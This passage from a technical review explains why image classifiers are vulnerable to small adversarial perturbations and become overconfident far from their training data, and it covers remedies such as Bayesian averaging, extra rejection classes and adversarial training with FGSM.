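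In the accompanying simulations, one step flipped all 10,000 samples once $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also found that one direction, the sum of all the $w_j$ each multiplied by its $a_j$, works for nearly any input.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks by splitting the change in the gradient into one term per layer. Each term can be bounded because the narrowest layer so far limits how many independent directions can reach the next. The proof requires a fixed depth because its constants grow with depth. When depth grows as a power of the input dimension $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so there may be no step that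 changes its decision.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives a proof that relies on less linearity. It shows that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, but does not require this in every direction around the image. This is difficult to show because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network's output. The gradient combines the first-layer weights $W$ with the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. Those slopes depend on $W$ only through the products $Wx$, and the rest of $W$ is random and independent of these products. The output after the step therefore reduces to averages over many units, which are predictable.

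*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives the first one-step theorem for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. For large enough images, the step works with probability at least 0.95. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

| Theorem | Networks | Restriction on width | Attack |
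|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat above $d$ | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | No layer exponentially wider than another | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Almost any activation | No upper limit | One gradient step |
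| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | Layers must narrow by a constant factor | One gradient step |

### From random weights to trained ones

A random network hasn't learned anything, so its errors under attack could in principle disappear with training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that they persist in networks with one hidden layer after "lazy" training, in which a very wide network fits its data while each unit's weights move only slightly from their random starting values. One gradient step of about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$ still changes these networks' classifications, whatever the training algorithm. In experiments on 0s and 1s from MNIST, shrunk to various sizes, the networks had test errors below 1%, and the smallest successful step closely followed the predicted $1/\sqrt d$ scaling.

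Wang and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples while limiting how far the weights could move from their initial values. PGD reduced accuracy to zero under a tight limit, but some networks resisted it completely when the limit was somewhat looser. The random-weight theorems therefore don't show that a network must be vulnerable once its weights have moved far from their initial values, as they generally do in networks trained for practical use.

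Ordinary training can still produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They constructed a robust network for such data, in which each hidden unit responds to only one training image and only a change comparable to the length of the image itself alters the decision. Gradient training instead tends towards networks that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights, and Vardi and colleagues proved that these networks are fragile.

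A linear classifier shows why one small step is enough. Suppose its weight vector is $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$, where the $x_i$ are 100 perpendicular training images, each of length $\sqrt d$, with labels $y_i = \pm1$. It gives every image the correct sign, with an output of size $d$. But $w$ has length $10\sqrt d$, so a step of only $\sqrt d/10$ brings the output to zero. If the classifier were built from just one image, the step would have to be ten times as long. The step is shorter with 100 images because it changes the contributions of all of them to the output at once. The bound in the theorem has the same form, about $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ training images.

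The proof requires fewer training images than there are input values in each image, so it does not cover MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. An extension allows more images if only a few of them lie exactly at the margin. In experiments with datasets much larger than the input dimension, the same small change still flipped almost all the labels.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) follows gradient descent step by step in a similar network and finds that the network learns averages of the features in the data, which small changes to the input can disrupt more easily than the individual features.

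### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised an early objection about dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The attack's effect grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary output $w\cdot x$ if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the ratio between the two would stay constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making each classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took an $\ell_2$ change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

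This result and the random-network theorems make different assumptions about how the ordinary output grows with the number of pixels, $d$. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels carry the same information and get similar weights, so their contributions add up and the output grows in proportion to $d$. With random weights, the contributions mostly cancel and the output grows only as $\sqrt d$. More pixels make the attack easier only if the correct class's lead grows more slowly than the attack's effect.

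Recent measurements suggest that this happens in practical networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of network designs. The image change needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. The measurements don't establish the cause. Some proofs show that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier if images are spread smoothly through the space of all possible images. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of that space that shrinks exponentially with resolution, which violates the assumption.

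Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that linear models don't always have adversarial examples. They built two classes of images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Moving an image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further produced an image that a person would also put in the other class. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the weights must also respond to something that people don't use to tell the classes apart.

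Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary is tilted. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose the two class centres each lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary, on opposite sides, and the boundary then tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. The training images stay on their correct sides, but the distance from each centre to the boundary falls to $\cos\theta$. At 84° this distance is about a tenth of its original value, while accuracy is almost unchanged. On MNIST, penalising large weights more strongly reduced the tilt of a linear classifier, so Tanay and Griffin regard the worst cases as a form of overfitting.

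The tilted boundary explains why ordinary test images don't reveal the problem, and it is compatible with a nearly linear network. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it places the errors just outside the set of natural images, and Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist within that set. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which cites this finding, proposes that the set of inputs a network recognises as a class has far too many dimensions.

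Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into a huge number of regions and is exactly linear within each. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. The line from a test image to its FGSM version crossed many regions. On one of their two image datasets, an ordinary network had a median of 1.36 times as many crossings per unit of distance in the FGSM direction as in a random one. They concluded that this falsifies the main assumption of the linear explanation.

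Counting the linear regions between an image and its adversarial version refutes the strict form of the linearity explanation, in which both lie in the same region. But the count doesn't measure how much the slope changes between regions. In the random network of Bubeck and colleagues, with 784 inputs and 100,000 hidden ReLU units, a step of length 1 in a random direction switches about 1,100 units. The units' contributions largely cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length and the network remains close to linear across more than a thousand regions.

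Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested this looser form by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way. The average error exceeded 250%, so the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the slopes further along. This is a more serious problem for the linear account, and it agrees with the finding that PGD often causes errors that FGSM misses. It still doesn't show that FGSM succeeds for some other reason. The total change in the loss depends only on the slope along the direction of the step:

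$$L(x+\epsilon s) - L(x) = \int_0^{\epsilon} s\cdot\nabla L(x+ts)\,dt, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x)$$

The gradient's components perpendicular to $s$could change greatly without affecting this integral, or its component along $s$ could reverse and make the attack fail. Either change could produce an overall error of 250%. The measurements are consistent with the weakest version of the linear account, in which the loss keeps rising far enough along the step to change the class. Montanari and Wu's theorem also requires linearity along only one direction.

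The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer region crossings than ordinary ones. A nearly linear network is easy to fool when its slope is steep compared with the lead of the correct class, and robust training can reduce that slope without making the network less linear.

### Features in the data and features in superposition

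None of this explains why training produces weights that respond to imperceptible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that these patterns help predict the label. As Montanari and Wu summarise the proposal, the data contain "non-robust features", which are predictive quantities that a tiny change to the image can alter greatly. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network uses these features alongside robust ones. An attack then changes real evidence that people don't see. This proposal is compatible with the linear account, which describes how the small changes add up.

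*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that the theory doesn't directly cover attacks that work without adding or removing such features. It calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind. If both kinds exist, FGSM's success rate alone can't show which one caused a given error.

The superposition account puts the weakness in the network's internal representation. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than $n$ by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this overlap causes adversarial examples. Suppose a target feature has a small overlap $c_i$ with each of many other features. On an ordinary image only a few of the others are active, and the network can suppress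 the resulting false signal with a threshold. An attacker can instead shift every one of them by a small amount $\delta$, each in the direction that helps, and produce a false signal of

$$\delta\sum_i |c_i|$$

This has the same form as the FGSM sum, with overlaps in place of weights.

The evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability is strongest in small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in one such model. It also cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension, although a third factor could drive both. The survey notes that the main deep-network test, on trained image networks, compared attacks with overlaps in the final layer but didn't recover the intermediate features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage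 Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, in experiments ranging from toy models to vision transformers, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### What these explanations predict about averaging

Averaging the outputs of linear models is the same as averaging their weights. Suppose each model's weights are the sum of a shared part, which the data determine, and an equally large random part that differs between models. Averaging twelve models shrinks the random part but leaves the shared part unchanged. If the correct class's lead comes entirely from the shared part, the input change needed to cause an error becomes about 36% larger than for a single model, and it would be only 41% larger with infinitely many models. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how much of the weakness the models share.

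Goodfellow and colleagues expected different networks trained on the same task to share most of their vulnerability to adversarial examples, because they thought that such networks all resemble the same linear classifier. They tested a softmax classifier on digits altered to fool a maxout network. When both models misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error of 91.1% when FGSM targeted the whole ensemble, compared with 89.4% for a single network.

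The random-network theorems lead to the same prediction for an attack on the average, even though independent random networks share nothing. The average of $M$ networks of the form Bubeck and colleagues studied, each with $k$ hidden units, is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\,F(x)$$

where $F$ is a random network of the same form with $Mk$ hidden units. Dividing by $\sqrt M$ doesn't change the sign, so one small step still fools the average of the raw outputs. An attack on just one member would leave the others almost unaffected, because their gradients are nearly perpendicular to its own. The members would then disagree, and a user could see that something was wrong.

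Under the assumptions of Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the harmful change depends only on the training data, so the same change fools every network that training can converge to. Every member of an ensemble of these networks therefore gives the wrong answer, and averaging their probabilities can't correct it.

For the other accounts, the predicted effect of averaging networks depends on where the weakness comes from. Networks trained on the same images should learn many of the same non-robust features, and averaging would leave those in place. Bugs specific to one network should largely average out. Averaging should also straighten a boundary that tilts in a different random direction in each network, but a tilt that comes from the data should remain. If the weakness comes from superposition, averaging may remove only part of it, because correlations and sparsity in the data influence which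 features overlap, so networks with the same training data may share some of the overlaps.

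## Why networks are confident on inputs unlike their training data

A network can be confidently wrong without an attacker. Random noise is often enough to cause this, and for ReLU networks, confidence provably approaches 100% as the input moves far from the training data in almost any direction. Averaging over weights can limit this effect, but it may do little for FGSM images. Although most of them are probably also unlike the training data, they lie very close to real images, and averaging is a remedy for distant inputs.

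### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ and track the logits as $\alpha$ increases. Their proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units, as well as max and average pooling.

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Each region is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

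In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the region's weights for that class and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$, called $k^*$ here, wins once $\alpha$ is large enough. Its confidence is

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x\;-\;(a_{k^*}-a_k)}}$$

Every slope difference in the exponents is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 92% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$.

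The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. This can fail where every unit in some layer is off and the output is constant, but Hein and colleagues think this is very unlikely to happen in all the regions that extend to infinity. The theorem also excludes rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope, which make up a negligible share of all directions. Neither condition depends on how the network was trained. Temperature scaling divides all the slopes by the same number, so it only delays the rise in confidence.

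Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training image $x_l$, and these terms vanish far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that all $K$ class probabilities lie within $\delta$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training image satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\delta)}$$

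where $A$ measures how much the coefficients differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, every probability is between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.2.

The argument also fails for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard size. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logits then stay bounded however far away the input is. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect, because it rescales new inputs with statistics from the training data. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But bounded logits can still produce extreme confidence. If the last layer receives 768 normalised features, they form a vector of length about 28. Two classes whose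 weights differ by a vector of length 1 can then have logits 28 apart, which gives a confidence indistinguishable from 100%.

### Why pixels need a separate test

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a classifier is overconfident on valid images, which has to be tested experimentally.

Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and scaled each one up until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so a typical clipped image is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured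 pixels. The networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, which are valid inputs but contain no object.

### Rubbish and fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that networks can be confident on noise even without this scaling. They gave their MNIST networks 10,000 "rubbish" images, with each pixel drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As a vector, such an image is about three times as long as a typical digit. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with a mean confidence of 92.8%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers made it on 59.8%, with a mean confidence of 70.8%, and a radial-basis network never did. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 93.4% on similar noise. It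 classified about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes.

Training can remove this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without reducing its accuracy on real images, but a single FGSM step from a noise image still fooled it.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for unrecognisable images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated a population of images and kept those the network assigned to a class with the highest confidence. On MNIST, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations. The search was less successful on ImageNet, where mutating individual pixels produced a median of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes exceeded 99%. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached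 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. On MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining, the algorithm still produced new images that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also assigned to the new class 45 of 70 recognisable images from the same kind of pattern generator, so it had partly learned to recognise the generator's style.

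Averaging a few networks helped only a little. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the mean output of three ImageNet networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with a confidence of at least 90%. Optimising images against the average itself is a harder test than giving the ensemble images that were evolved against one of its networks.

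Pictures of things a network wasn't trained to classify are a more realistic problem than noise. Rashid and colleagues set each classifier's confidence threshold so that it accepted 95% of its own test images, then measured how many images unlike its training data it also accepted. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 51.1% of them, averaged over six test sets that included house numbers, classrooms and noise. One trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 77.2%. These networks are small, so the figures may not apply to large modern models.

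### Averaging over weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks whose weights follow a bell curve instead of having fixed values. For a given input, let $m$ be the mean of the logit over the possible weights and $v$ its variance. The average probability has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

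$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The more the sampled networks disagree about the logit, the closer the average moves to 50%.

Suppose that at distance $t$ along a ray the logit has mean $m = 0.5t$ and variance $v = 0.25t^2$. A network with its weights fixed at their mean is 99.3% confident at $t = 10$ and tends to 100%. The averaged model has almost the same confidence as the fixed one at $t = 1$ (61.7% against 62.2%), but at $t = 10$ it has only 82%. As $t$ grows, the 1 under the square root stops mattering and $t$ cancels:

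$$\frac{0.5\,t}{\sqrt{\pi\cdot 0.25\,t^2/8}} \approx 1.60, \qquad \sigma(1.60)\approx 0.83$$

The confidence therefore levels off near 83%. Far along the ray, nearly every sampled network predicts one class with almost full confidence, but the networks don't all predict the same class. The slope of the logit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is positive for about 84% of the samples, and the average predicted probability is close to that fraction.

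The limit depends on how uncertain the slope is, and it can be high. If the standard deviation were a third of the mean, the confidence would level off at about 99.2%. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a general limit for models that treat all the weights as random, and another for models that do this only in the last layer. With last-layer mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence far away is at most

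$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction the model is most certain about. Both results rely on the approximation above, and both cover only two classes.

Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which centres the bell curve on the weights of an already trained network and makes it wide in directions where the loss is flat. Averaging predictions over the last layer's weights reduced the mean confidence on noise scaled up by a factor of 100 from about 99–100% to between 51% and 68%, depending on the dataset. It also lowered the confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4% for two CIFAR-10 classes. They had also used uniform noise to choose the width of the prior, so they tested the model on a kind of input they had tuned it for.

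There is no theorem for more than two classes, and in experiments last-layer averaging did not always reduce confidence enough. On noise scaled by 2,000, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but an MNIST network's confidence stayed at 99.9%. An approximation covering all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

### Remedies for a single network

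A deterministic network can also learn to be doubtful. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised any confident prediction on them. In a stronger version, they first used PGD to find the image with the highest confidence within 0.3 of each noise image, and trained on that instead. These are the mean confidences, in percent, of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
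|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images (PGD, budget 0.1) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |

Training on plain noise removed the overconfidence on plain noise, but a small search around each noise image still found inputs that made the network overconfident. Training on the worst case near each noise image fixed this without reducing test accuracy. Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The theorem still applies to these networks. After the stronger training, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

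An extra class for unfamiliar inputs can provide an actual guarantee if its logit grows faster than the others. Let $G_j(x)$ be the values that enter the last layer. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of them. Rashid and colleagues give the extra class the logit

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_j w_j\,G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

and train it on a collection of unrelated images. Far along a ray, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the distance and the extra one in proportion to its square. If the largest ordinary logit is $5t$ and the extra one is $0.01t^2$, the extra class takes over at $t = 500$. Rashid and colleagues proved that, for almost any direction, a ReLU network with this class eventually classifies the input as unfamiliar.

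Their comparison with other methods shows that success on distant inputs doesn't guarantee success on realistic ones. The table gives the percentage of off-distribution inputs that each classifier accepts at the threshold described above. The distant inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, distant | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
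| Standard training | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Training for uniform probabilities on unrelated images | 100.0 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Density model fitted to the last hidden layer | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

The density model rejected every distant input but still accepted many realistic ones. Training for uniform probabilities did the reverse on CIFAR-10. The ordinary extra class had an average failure rate of 20% over five runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, as would happen if one run failed completely and the other four succeeded completely. Squaring the features removed the failures on distant inputs and made little difference on realistic ones.

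### Are adversarial examples off-distribution?

An FGSM image is much closer to the training data than any of these inputs. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 moves an image at most 1.74 in $\ell_2$ distance. The scaled noise on which an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 260. But a small step can still leave the data distribution if real images fill only a thin part of the space.

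Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on artificial images of letters. A known function generated each letter from a font and a few settings such as rotation and scale. The images this function can produce form a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. For each image attacked with PGD, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold. That point was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image away from the manifold nearly at a right angle. A cruder test on real handwritten characters gave the same result.

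*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a generative model, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is, to compare clean CIFAR-10 images with images attacked by FGSM and three other methods at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model gave the attacked images systematically lower likelihoods, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

These findings support calling most adversarial examples off-distribution, but they don't explain why the classifier gets them wrong. Song and colleagues found that random noise of the same size also lowers the likelihood, without a comparable loss of accuracy. Nearly any small change that ignores the structure of the data, not just an attack, also leaves the manifold at close to a right angle. For example, in a space of 784 pixels, a random step from a flat ten-dimensional manifold has about 99% of its length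 at right angles to it.

Low likelihood is also weak evidence that a large image is unlike the training data. A change that lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.01 bits per input value makes a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, nearly two billion times less likely.

Song and colleagues built a defence on the idea that low likelihood causes the errors. It adjusts each pixel towards a more probable value before classification. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 32% to 70%. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to below 10% with a stronger attack at 8/255. They also found that images can fool the classifier even when the generative model assigns them a higher likelihood than the natural originals.

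Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues made them by changing a generator's input settings instead of an image's pixels, and required the true class to stay the same. The resulting errors came from meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually involved larger pixel changes. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on them improved accuracy on normal test data. More training data didn't make the networks more robust to attacks that leave the manifold, so the two kinds of error seem to need different remedies.

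### Why a cure at a distance can fail nearby

The averaging formula lowers confidence only where the variance of the logit is large. If all the weights of the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs are equally and independently uncertain, this variance is proportional to the squared length of the image. Scaling the image by ten therefore multiplies the variance by 100, while an FGSM step on an image of length 30 increases the variance by at most 12%. FGSM moved this classifier's logit from +2 to about −2.8. If the variance was 1 before the attack, the averaged model gives the wrong class a probability of about 91%, compared with 94% for the fixed weights.

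In practice, uncertainty about the weights varies more between directions than in this example. The training data barely constrain the weights along directions in which the data hardly vary, so a step off the manifold could raise the variance by more than it does here. But the denominator in the formula is always positive, so this kind of averaging can change only the model's confidence, not which of the two classes it predicts. Any image that fools the network with its weights at their mean therefore also fools the averaged model.

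The extra class with squared features has a similar limitation, because its guarantee relies on its logit outgrowing the ordinary one over long distances. At $t = 10$ in the earlier example, the ordinary logit is 50 and the extra one is only 1. Whether the class reacts to an attacked photograph depends on what it learned in training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Hein and colleagues hoped that training a network to be less confident on noise would also make it less confident on attacked images, and to some extent it did. Training on worst-case noise reduced the mean confidence on attacked house numbers from 100% to 36.9%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced confidence on worst-case noise to 1.3%, but confidence on attacked images was still 86.3%, higher than the 72.8% on ordinary test images.

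Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, designed networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs by multiplying each unit's output by a factor that falls towards zero as the unit's input moves away from a learned centre. After retraining, an MNIST network of these units gave almost all random images equal probabilities for all ten digits. A version with longer retraining did the same for FGSM images at every perturbation size tested, so the attack produced no confident errors. Fully trained networks of these units for recordings of spoken words made practically no confident predictions on white noise, but PGD produced confident errors in them as reliably as in an ordinary network.

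## Networks trained on one-step attacks, and what resisting FGSM shows

When a network is trained on FGSM images, the training loss covers only the images that FGSM produces. The network can lower this loss equally well by resisting every change within the budget or by having a gradient that leads FGSM to produce ineffective changes. Large networks trained this way have repeatedly ended up with such gradients instead of real robustness.

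### Training on FGSM images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary loss and loss under attack:

$$\tilde L(x) = \tfrac12\,L(x) + \tfrac12\,L\bigl(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\bigr)$$

The attack was recomputed at every training step, so the network always trained on input changes based on its current weights. But in a deep network, the loss on these altered inputs only estimates the worst-case loss, and training can lower the estimate without lowering the worst-case loss.

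On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, this training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced a large maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. The network remained very confident in its mistakes, though. Its mean confidence on the attacked digits it still got wrong was 81.4%, compared with 97.6% before.

The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the attack used its own gradient. This is unexpected because an attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later cited this result as an early hint that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to transfer attacks.

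### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first attempt on ImageNet, which trained Inception v3, a convolutional image network, on FGSM images. Strangely, the trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of test images that FGSM had changed by eight brightness levels, compared with 76.6% of unchanged test images.

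Kurakin and colleagues think this happens because FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient. A single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They called this label leaking, and counted a label as leaked when the network classified the FGSM image correctly but misclassified a matching image made without the true label. They also found it in the 2014 MNIST network, where 79 of 10,000 labels leaked at a budget of 0.3. That was too few to notice because the attack caused many more errors than it prevented.

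Kurakin and colleagues therefore switched to an attack that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which doesn't require the true label. When they used this attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on ordinary images and 72.0–73.4% on attacked ones. They advise against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

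Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack had no access to the true labels. In its measurements, small steps in the attack direction lowered the loss of networks trained on one-step attacks. A distorted loss surface could produce the rise in accuracy even if the perturbation carried no information about the label.

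Removing the true label also did not protect against stronger attacks. The network of Kurakin and colleagues was 73.9% accurate against a single step towards the least likely class with a budget of 16 levels. When they repeated the attack in small steps within the same budget, accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of a network with ordinary training.

### Loss surfaces that bend around each image

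Tramèr and colleagues found that this network's loss curved sharply close to each image. They argue that one-step training has two ideal solutions. The loss can be low everywhere within the budget, or low only where the one-step attack lands.

Their measurements point to the second solution. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with only 7% on the network trained on one-step attacks. The trained network's gradients were larger, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the attack was weaker because the gradients pointed the wrong way, not because they were too small.

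If the bend is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x'} L(x')\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is Gaussian noise. The attack still needs only one gradient. The table gives ImageNet error rates in percent for versions of the attacks that target the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256.

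| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
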